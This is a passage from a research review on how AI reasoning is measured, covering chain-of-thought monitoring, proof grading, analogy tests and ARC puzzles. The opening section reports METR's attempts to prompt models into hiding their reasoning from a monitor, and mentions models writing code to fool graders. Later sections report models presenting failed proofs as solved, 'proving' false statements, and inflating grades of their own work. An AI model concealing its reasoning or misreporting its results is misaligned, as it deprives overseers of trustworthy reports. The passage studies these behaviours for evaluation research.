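At these rates, most flags would be false alarms if clue use were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would flag about 39 runs per 1,000, and only one would be a real case. METR's runs may also have been easier to classify than real ones. The clue-using runs involved problems the models couldn't solve, while the other runs involved problems they could sometimes solve, so an abrupt answer after a failed attempt would reveal that the model had used a clue. METR also had to strongly instruct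 the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

METR tried to make the models hide their reasoning. Expert prompt writers spent 119 hours on this, and one prompt told the model to think like a caveman who feels answers from trees and stars. The resulting chains of thought attributed the numbers to the stars, but they usually still showed the arithmetic, and the strange text made them easy to detect. Training a model to conceal its reasoning might work better than prompting, but METR didn't test that.

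METR's results support reading chains of thought to catch behaviour that takes planning, such as writing code to fool a grading program. They give much less reason to rely on the chains to reveal simple influences. METR points out that a model may consider an applicant's race when reviewing a CV and leave no sign of it in the chain.

### Correct answers and valid proofs

Checking validity is easier, because a mathematician can do it from the text alone. Validity and faithfulness are easy to confuse. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes earlier work that found a gap of about 16 percentage points between the correctness of answers and of chains, and called this a gap in "reasoning faithfulness". But an incorrect chain may be a faithful record of bad reasoning, as in the last two rows of the baker example.

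In 2025 the best models matched or beat top human competitors on AIME, the competition with whole-number answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 of them on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experts independently graded each solution out of 7, following the Olympiad's conventions, for a maximum of 42 points across the six problems.

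DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points (30%), although it was released after the problems were public. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, and the seven lowest-scoring models got 2.0 or less. The models' responses almost always presented the problem as solved. The calculations were generally sound, but the solutions contained unjustified leaps, dismissed crucial steps as trivial, or generalized from a few small cases without proof.

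Guessing a pattern from small cases can earn full marks when only the answer counts. Problem 5 asks for every positive integer *k* that makes a certain expression a whole number for all *n*, and the answer is the even numbers. Someone could guess this from small cases, but no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on the problem. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

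Olympiad problems are harder than AIME problems, so the low scores don't by themselves show that correct answers come with invalid steps. For a fairer comparison, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had experts check the proofs behind correct answers to the same competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

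Human graders also make mistakes. Two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had marked. Dekoninck and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent and solve (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904 to estimate that each judge's error rate, *p*, is about 5%. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and both judges can easily miss a subtle one. The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 5%.

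Judges also have to decide how large a gap in a proof is acceptable. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts graded university-level proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, where a fundamental logical failure earns 0.25 and an oversight in the exposition earns 0.9. A pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how serious an error is.

### Proof scores since 2025

Models' scores on proofs rose quickly. *MathArena* (2025) reported that the best models scored below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98.2% on that year's USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes an expanded version of the same project. The table compares several models' scores on final-answer competitions and two tests of proof.

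| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements not "proved" (BrokenArXiv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |

Models still rank differently on final answers than on proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but scored 21 points lower on proofs. The USAMO has too few problems (six) to rank models precisely, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise alone. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* also finds that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models.

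Expert grading is slow, so evaluators increasingly use LLM graders. Petrov and colleagues tested some in 2025 and found that they graded poorly, even when given a grading scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while experts gave them 0.9. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was much closer to the experts overall but was biased towards solutions from OpenAI models.

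Newer automatic graders are better. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4's totals for three models were within a percentage point of the final human-reviewed scores. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.1%, compared with a reviewed score of 47.0%. The human reviewers worked after the automatic grading, which may have moved their scores closer to the automatic ones. Agreement on averages can also hide errors on individual proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with human ones at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but it recommends human checks on individual grades.

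Combining the two kinds of check takes fewer resources. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) use problems with known answers and have a fairly small model compare each solution's answer with the known one, then look for missing steps. On 200 solutions, this method was right 93.5% of the time, judged against GPT-5.4's verdicts after people had resolved the disagreements.

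BrokenArXiv, the last column of the table, gives models false statements to prove, each made by altering a result from a recent research paper. Any proof of a false statement must contain an invalid step, so the grader doesn't have to find that step and only checks whether the model claims to have a proof. GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on the USAMO, claimed to prove about 62% of the false statements. This may partly be deference to the request for a proof, since Olympiad problems never ask for a proof of something false. A high Olympiad score is good evidence that a model can write valid proofs of true statements, but not that its claim to have proved something can be trusted.

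## Word and letter-string analogies as a measure of abstraction

In an analogy question, the solver is given three terms and must supply the fourth, as in "hand is to glove as foot is to what?" To answer "sock", the solver seems to need to find the relation between the first two terms and apply it to the third, which is why evaluators use analogies as a proxy for abstraction. The proxy works well for people. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) point out that people who are good at verbal analogies are usually good at visual and mathematical ones too, and that analogy tests are among the best measures of fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. But those correlations come from human test-takers, and a computer can complete some analogies by methods no person would use.

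### Word vectors

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained small neural networks to represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar vectors. To complete "man is to king as woman is to what?", they calculated

*x* = king − man + woman

and answered with the word whose vector was closest to *x*, which was "queen". Subtracting "man" from "king" seemed to leave something like royalty, which they could then add to "woman".

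Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that part of this success came from the scoring procedure, which doesn't allow any of the three input words as an answer. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with "king" at (8, 2), "queen" at (8, 5), "man" at (2, 2) and "woman" at (2, 3). Then *x* is (8, 3), which is closer to "king" than to "queen". The program answers "queen" only because "king" is excluded. It would give the same answer if it ignored "man" and "woman" and looked for the nearest neighbour of "king". Linzen found that this cruder method did well on some kinds of analogy, and that accuracy fell sharply when the input words were allowed as answers.

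The offset often does better than the nearest neighbour alone. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) defends the idea behind the formula, which gets its name because the four vectors form a parallelogram if the offset is the same in both pairs. Still, a correct "queen" is poor evidence that a system has found a relation and applied it to new material. Large language models learn word vectors too, and researchers who test them for abstraction now mostly use problems where the vectors help less.

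### GPT-3 against students

Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", how should "i j k l" change? Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

Webb and colleagues wrote a large set of these problems with six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. In harder versions, which they call generalisations, the second string differs in form from the first. For example, it might be in reverse order or consist of numbers. They gave the problems to GPT-3, without training it on them, and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

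GPT-3 did better than the students on average, with an odds ratio of 1.76. On a problem that a student had a 50% chance of getting right, GPT-3 had about a 64% chance. The kinds of problem that students found hard were mostly hard for GPT-3 too (a correlation of 0.7). GPT-3 also did well on problems that moved from letters to words. For example, if "a b c" changes to "a b d", the natural answer for "cold cool warm" is "cold cool hot".

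The study had three other parts. GPT-3 did well on verbal analogies of the hand-and-glove type. It also beat the average of 40 students on digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers modelled on a well-known intelligence test, although the best student got every one right. People did better than both GPT-3 and GPT-4 at choosing which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that nobody had trained it for directly.

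### New alphabets

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 may already have encountered the letter-string problems, since many web pages discuss them. They also questioned whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a language model. To make the problems less familiar, they shuffled the alphabet, included the new order in the prompt and increased the step between letters from one place to two. They tested GPT-3 and 121 students at the University of Washington.

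The students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It stayed near its original level only for sorting and for removing a repeated letter, which never require a letter from outside the strings. Hodel and West take this as evidence that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet and that its earlier success came from familiar material. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-3 could reason by analogy and was simply bad at locating letters in an unfamiliar order.

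A problem of this kind is now often called a counterfactual task, a term from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One of the paper's examples is arithmetic in base 9, where 15 + 14 is 30. A model with a general method for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while one that relies on familiar sums should do worse.

### One item and five answers

Suppose an alphabet runs p, a, k, t, e and "p a k" changes to "p a t". How should "a k t" change?

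| Answer | A rule that produces it |
|---|---|
| a k e | Move the last letter one place along the new alphabet |
| a k u | Move the last letter one place along the ordinary alphabet |
| a k t | Replace the last letter with "t" |
| a k p | Move the last letter two places along the new alphabet, returning to the start after "e" |
| a k c | Move the last letter nine places along the ordinary alphabet, returning to the start after "z" |

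Evaluators mark only "a k e" as correct. This answer suggests that the solver found the relation "next letter" and applied it to the new string. But in such a short alphabet, "e" is also the only letter that hasn't appeared in the question, so a solver could pick it by elimination. This is less likely in real tests, which use longer alphabets.

"A k u" is harder to interpret, because a solver could reach it with or without abstracting the relation. The letters "k" and "t" are nine places apart in the ordinary alphabet, so a solver using that alphabet consistently could not get "next letter" from the example and would answer "a k c". Perhaps the solver found the relation in the new alphabet and then slipped back into the old one out of habit. In that case it can abstract but lacks the separate skill of keeping to an unfamiliar order. Or perhaps it has seen so many "next letter" puzzles that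 it assumed the rule without checking the example, in which case it hasn't abstracted anything.

The other errors have different causes. The answer "a k p" looks like a counting mistake. The answer "a k t" follows a less abstract rule that still fits the example perfectly, so marking it wrong reflects the test-writer's idea of the best answer.

### Lewis and Mitchell's tests

*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) varied the alphabet more systematically. Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and kept the step at one place. Three GPT models and 136 people recruited online took the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) later added harder problems and more participants. The table gives each group's average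 accuracy in the larger study across all the alphabets it faced.

| | No generalisation | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell when the alphabet changed, most of all with symbols. On the hardest problems, people and models both did badly with every alphabet, so those results are weak evidence about robustness. GPT-3 looks close to people in the second column, but it was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell ran the symbol problems with one generalisation. People found those problems much harder than the others.

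Lewis and Mitchell's participants, who knew they would lose their payment if they failed the attention checks, also did better on Webb and colleagues' original simple problems than the UCLA students had. The GPT models generally scored below this higher human average, even with the ordinary alphabet. Whether a model outperforms people can therefore depend on which people took the test and how hard they tried.

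Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could use the new alphabets at all by asking them which letter came before or after another. GPT-4 was almost always right, even for letters that had moved. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. In alphabets with two letters moved, it named the preceding letter correctly only 49% of the time when the question involved a moved letter.

They also classified a sample of wrong answers. Of the human errors, 39% followed a valid alternative rule, like "a k t" above, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. The models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which very few people did. If evaluators gave credit for any valid rule, the gap between people and models would probably be wider.

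### Whether the models were failing to count

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a new alphabet tests more than analogy, because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list. This requires precise counting, and language models are known to count badly. Webb and colleagues therefore used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, which begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, to test a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

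In one problem, "q a h v" changes to "q a h m", and the model has to change "k w b f" in the same way. Without being told to use code or that positions mattered, GPT-4 wrote a short program that looked up each letter's position in the problem's reordered alphabet. The first string became 12, 13, 14, 15 and the second 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 identified the change as a two-place shift of the last letter, wrote code to shift "f" in the same way, and correctly answered "k w b t".

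When it could use code, GPT-4 did about as well as the 196 people who took the test, though neither scored very high. GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems, or about 58%. It did nearly as well on a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers had just made up, which is good evidence that it hadn't memorised Hodel and West's problems.

In this comparison, GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code could write out its working, so the working might have caused the improvement. The journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), under the same title, addresses this problem. Prompting for a chain of thought helped GPT-4, but it remained well below both people and GPT-4 with code. When the model that could run code was told not to, its accuracy was 22.5%, almost the same as the 21.7% of ordinary GPT-4, so the code itself evidently caused the improvement.

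Lewis and Mitchell object that a solver can complete these problems without knowing that "b" is the sixth letter, as long as it understands what "next" means in the new alphabet. Hofstadter and Mitchell had kept arithmetic out of letter-string problems because they wanted to study general ways of making analogies. Turning the letters into numbers also replaces an unfamiliar sequence with a familiar one. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as ones they know, and that GPT-4 generated the conversion itself.

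Code helped much less with some kinds of problem. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 with code solved none of the 20 problems about repairing a sequence and 6 of the 20 sorting problems, compared with 37 of 40 problems of the other kinds when the step was one place. Many of the errors followed a valid alternative rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters of a string instead of sorting it. These failures therefore show that GPT-4 missed the intended answer more than that it was unable to find a rule.

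Two findings about GPT-4's knowledge of letter order seem to conflict but are compatible. Lewis and Mitchell found that it could nearly always name the next letter. But when Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters were, with a true distance of no more than two places either way, it was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than picking one of those few distances at random. An analogy requires a model to recognize how one letter changed into another and then apply the same change elsewhere, and a model may be able to do only the second. In a reordered alphabet where "k", "t" and "e" are consecutive, it may be able to name "e" when asked what follows "t", yet fail to notice, when it sees "k" change to "t", that "t" is the next letter.

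The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. Webb and colleagues treat working out the distance between letters as preparation for the analogy, while for Lewis and Mitchell, seeing that "t" follows "k" in a new alphabet is close to the abstraction they set out to test. Calling the failure a counting problem is fair when the letters are two places apart, but seems hard to justify when they are one place apart, as in all of Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems.

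Webb and colleagues' defence also weakens their original case. They now say there is no particular reason to expect mental processes that go together in people to go together in models, so a model could be good at analogies and bad at counting. That is reasonable, but they had earlier taken GPT-3's success on digit matrices as evidence of a core capacity for analogy, partly because people's scores on different kinds of analogy test correlate. If correlations in people don't carry over to models, they can't support that inference.

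### Failures with nothing to count

The results of Lewis and Mitchell's other tests are harder to explain by counting. In the original digit matrices, the missing number is always in the bottom right corner. When they moved the gap to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either's accuracy.

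When asked where the gap was in a simple matrix, GPT-4 was right for all nine positions, so an inability to find the gap doesn't explain its failures. It may still have lacked another skill the task requires. A gap at the end only requires the model to continue the text, while a gap in the middle requires it to also use what comes after the gap and to answer out of sequence. But a solver that has worked out the rule of the matrix should be able to apply it at any position, as people evidently can.

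On the 18 story problems, GPT-4 was right 86% of the time and people 78%. GPT-4 was right every time when the correct story came first and 72% of the time when it came second, while people scored 78% in either order.

In one of the original stories, a mule sees some pears, decides they are probably rotten, and then can't reach them to find out. In the matching story, a girl called Cindy suspects that some records are bad and can't afford to buy them. The wording is parallel almost sentence for sentence, so a solver could choose correctly by comparing it. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove this clue. GPT-4's score fell from 86% (31 of 36) to 72% (26 of 36), and people's fell from 78% to 70%. With so few stories, the difference between the two declines could easily be chance. The human decline suggests that people were using the wording too.

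Tests with larger sets of stories have given similar results. Lewis and Mitchell cite a benchmark of more than 1,000 story problems on which people did much better than every model tested, particularly when the two stories had little surface similarity. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes another story test in which larger models outperformed smaller ones, but their advantage shrank as the stories got longer.

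In the University of Amsterdam's *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), Lewis and Mitchell conclude that GPT models "often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension". Their experiments support the claim about superficial patterns for the models they tested, at least on some tasks. The experiments do not establish that the models lack deep comprehension, because Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge in their paper that they did not study how people or models arrived at their answers.

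### A control for helper skills

A failure on an unfamiliar variant shows a lack of abstraction only if the solver had every other skill the variant requires. Asking for the next letter, as Lewis and Mitchell did, tests one of those skills separately. A better control would use the same strings and alphabets as the analogies but state the rule, for example "replace the last letter of 'a k t' with the next letter in this alphabet". The model would then need the other skills but would not have to infer the rule.

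Suppose two models, C and D, get the following results.

| | Rule stated | Rule to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet (C and D) | 98% | 90% |
| New alphabet, C | 50% | 46% |
| New alphabet, D | 95% | 46% |

C and D score the same on the analogies alone. In the ordinary alphabet, each model's score on inferred rules is 92% of its score on stated ones (90 divided by 98). If inference were just as reliable in the new alphabet, C should get 92% of 50%, or 46%, and it does. C's problem is therefore carrying out the rule. D should get about 87% but gets 46%, so it has trouble finding the rule in unfamiliar material.

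D might still be failing because it can't tell how far apart "k" and "t" are. The tester could list the steps in the prompt ("p is followed by a, a is followed by k", and so on) so that the model never has to count. A rise in D's accuracy to near 87% would support Webb and colleagues' explanation, while accuracy that stayed near 46% would support Lewis and Mitchell's.

Code execution is a less exact control because it supplies several skills together. It finds positions, measures distances, applies the change and turns the result back into letters. Researchers studying grid puzzles also compare models with and without code execution, as in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). For digit matrices, *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) suggests checking whether a model's internal representations encode the relations in the problem.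 That would help with a case like "a k u", where we can't tell from the answer alone whether the model found the rule.

### Newer models

Both sides of the letter-string dispute tested pre-2025 models that were not trained to reason at length, and Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for future work. Evidence from other tasks about newer models is mixed.

Some of the evidence favours Webb and colleagues. In a sample of reasoning that OpenAI published, the early reasoning model o1 solves a cipher by converting letters to their positions in the alphabet, without running any code. It converts "f" and "j" to 6 and 10, averages them to get 8, and converts that to "h". GPT-4 needed a program for this step, although o1 used the ordinary alphabet here and OpenAI presumably chose an example that worked. If reasoning models can do the same with a shuffled alphabet, much of the failure that Hodel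 and West found may disappear.

*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tested four models released after GPT-4, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, against 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. It used the same letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. According to Lewis and Mitchell, the models did poorly on the variations compared with people. None of the four was a reasoning model, so the result shows only that the problem persisted after GPT-4.

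More recent evidence from riddles supports Lewis and Mitchell for most models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles that depend on a trick with versions where the plain answer is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.8% on the trick riddles to 48.3% on the plain versions. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a trick in 78% of the plain versions and GPT-5.4 in 68%. Difficulty with counting can't explain these errors, although it might be reasonable to look for a trick in anything that reads like a riddle. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 3.4% of the plain versions and got 91.1% of them right, so the habit isn't an unavoidable result of learning from text.

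## Grid puzzles and the rules models use to solve them

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a set of analogies in pictures. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An ARC puzzle gives several examples of the change, while a letter-string problem usually gives one, so fewer rules fit an ARC puzzle. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

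In one puzzle of this kind, each starting grid contains several coloured shapes, and the finished grid is the same but without the highest and lowest shapes. The solver should remove the highest and lowest shapes from the new grid, whatever their size or colour.

### Skill and the experience behind it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks such as board games. Developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. His ARC puzzles therefore require only basic knowledge about objects, numbers and simple geometry, and each puzzle has its own rule.

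Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) show in *ConceptARC at Scale* how easily more data can improve a model's skill. They trained a network with only 18 million parameters from scratch on 1,600 new ARC-style puzzles and tested it on ten further grids from each. It got 17.6% of the test grids right with three worked examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. The eight large reasoning models in the study saw three examples and scored 63.5% at best. The small network isn't the better abstract reasoner by Chollet's definition, because it needed eight times as many examples of each rule.

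*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test built around one type of puzzle may measure skill at those puzzles instead of general intelligence. The objection is weaker if the score is meant to measure only abstraction, but it still matters whether a solver's rules would work outside those puzzles.

### From 3% to above 90%

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI systems scored below 20% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, until 2024. Reasoning models then solved most of these puzzles, and the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, moved on to ARC-AGI-2. The new puzzles have the same format but harder rules, many of which combine several steps.

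OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the best entry in the 2025 contest, which limits computing power, reached 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90%, at a cost that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

People don't solve every puzzle either. ARC-AGI-2's designers kept only puzzles that at least two human testers had solved within two attempts, so people can solve each one, but a typical person might not solve them all. On a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, people averaged 64%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, cites this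 figure.

Scores may have risen because models have acquired the ability. Each puzzle has a new rule and the scored puzzles aren't public, so a model can't simply recite answers. Alternatively, scores may have risen because developers now train models for the format. Programs can generate thousands of ARC-style puzzles, and *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic trained o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. Training on those puzzles is legitimate, but Chollet's definition counts such experience against the score, and outsiders don't know how much of it a model has had.

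A small test of GPT-5.2 supports both readings. Models normally receive the grids as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for colours. When Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. The digits are arbitrary, so replacing them should barely affect a solver that works with shapes and colours. Some of the drop may have occurred because rows of symbols are harder for a model to read, but some of GPT-5.2's skill was evidently tied to the usual format. It still solved about four-fifths as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as before, which is hard to explain if it had learned only the format.

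### Checking the rule as well as the grid

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) made those rules easier to study by grouping simpler puzzles around concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". It covers 16 concepts, with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, or 480 test grids in total.

Beger and colleagues gave these puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes as text and sometimes as images. They asked each model for its output grid and its rule in words. Members of the team then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the abstraction the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them.

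The puzzle about the highest and lowest shapes produced all three kinds of rule. Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encodes each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which doesn't fit the examples.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of the input. Claude instead listed the numbers that appeared least often and picked the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

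The table compares how often each model got the grid right with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. All three models could run Python. The text figures for intended rules follow from the percentages that Beger and colleagues give for correct and incorrect grids.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Image: correct grid | Image: intended rule |
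|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When the puzzles were given as text, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude. o3's accuracy was about 20 points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. A few of those points came from Claude presenting correct grids in the wrong format, but most of the gap remains when those grids are counted as correct.

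People gave an unintended or incorrect rule with about 7% of their correct grids. Nearly a fifth of the rules they gave with correct grids were too unclear to classify, and the figure is 9% without them. The human data came from the 2023 study, whose participants had seen the puzzles as images. o3 gave both a correct grid and an intended rule on 55% of the test grids. People did so on at least 54%, or about 67% if their unclear rules were intended as often as their clear ones. The experimenters collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong.

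Whether o3 beat people on ConceptARC depends on which human accuracy figure one uses. People got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt, slightly fewer than o3. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives a higher human figure on the same benchmark, 91%, presumably because it allows further attempts. It gives 25% for GPT-4.

### Whether an unintended rule is a worse rule

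Sorting shapes by colour number looks odd to a person who sees colours, but a model receives the colours as digits, which have an order. People might use that order too if they had to work from the digits, though Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this. Their results do undermine the inference they set out to challenge, that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction.

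Some unintended rules are also less general. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule would work on all of the puzzle's test grids, so accuracy on them would not reveal it. It would fail on a similar puzzle in which the bottom shape was a solid block.

It is less certain that the models used the rules they stated. In over 90% of the cases examined, a model's stated rule matched its own grid, whether or not the grid was correct. But in the middle-colour puzzle, the intended rule and Claude's rule give the same answer, so a match doesn't show which one Claude used. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, its rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54–56% of cases. Each model's overall percentages varied much less, so they are better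 evidence of its general habits than a single stated rule is of how it solved a puzzle.

Classifying the rules takes judgement, but people did it fairly consistently. Four people independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time (kappa = 0.70).

### When accuracy understates abstraction

With images, the pattern reverses. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the test grids but got only 29.2% of the grids right, and Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put a shape slightly out of place or mixed up colours. These visual errors affected about half of o3's responses and 77% of Gemini's, so Gemini's 5.8% mostly reflects its visual accuracy rather than its capacity for abstraction.

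Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A rule counts as intended if its wording captures the idea, while a grid fails if one cell is wrong. The same strictness may lower scores with text. On puzzles about cleaning up stray marks, where the answer reproduces most of a large grid, o3 got 47% right and people 89%. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 got 80% and people 61%. But the size of the answer can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the models' rules that fitted the examples in clean-up puzzles were unintended.

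### Ten grids from one rule

Testing a rule on more grids is another way to check it without relying on the model's description. Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that generates puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, with as many grids per puzzle as needed, and used ten test grids for each puzzle. The best reasoning model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

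Qwen may have had the right rule for more than the 23% of puzzles it completed, because a solver that knows the rule but gets one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right just 35% of the time. But if Qwen had the same 63.5% chance of solving every grid, it would complete only about 1% of the puzzles. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, as one would expect if it had found a reliable rule for some and not for others.

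Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the model's hidden state after it had read a puzzle's examples. They checked how often puzzles that shared a label had more similar states than puzzles that didn't, with 50% expected by chance. The figure peaked at 73.4% when the label was the operation involved, such as recolouring or moving a shape, and was 64.5% at the same layer when the label was the ConceptARC concept. It barely fell when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model seems to represent what a rule does to a grid more strongly than the spatial idea behind it, though the researchers haven't shown that it uses this information to solve the puzzles.

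### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than complete a grid. PotARCin tests five other uses of the rule behind each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle. The model has to write a program that carries out the rule, judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

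GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 84–89% of the ordinary grids. These three and two other models passed all five tests on 21–58% of puzzles, 25 to 52 points below each model's ordinary score. As with WikiProfile's four questions, much of that drop comes from requiring a pass every time. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time.

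The changes in ranking are more informative because they indicate that the ordinary score misses some differences in how well models can use a rule. Kimi K2.5 completed fewer ordinary grids than MiniMax M2.5 (63.4% against 72.9%) but passed all five tests nearly twice as often (38.6% against 20.6%).

Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another test, the mistaken answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. A low rate is almost guaranteed here, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. A better comparison used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. Running all five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while running one test five times did so in 20.2%. Most of the failures could therefore have come from ordinary unreliability, and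 a smaller share from the change of task.

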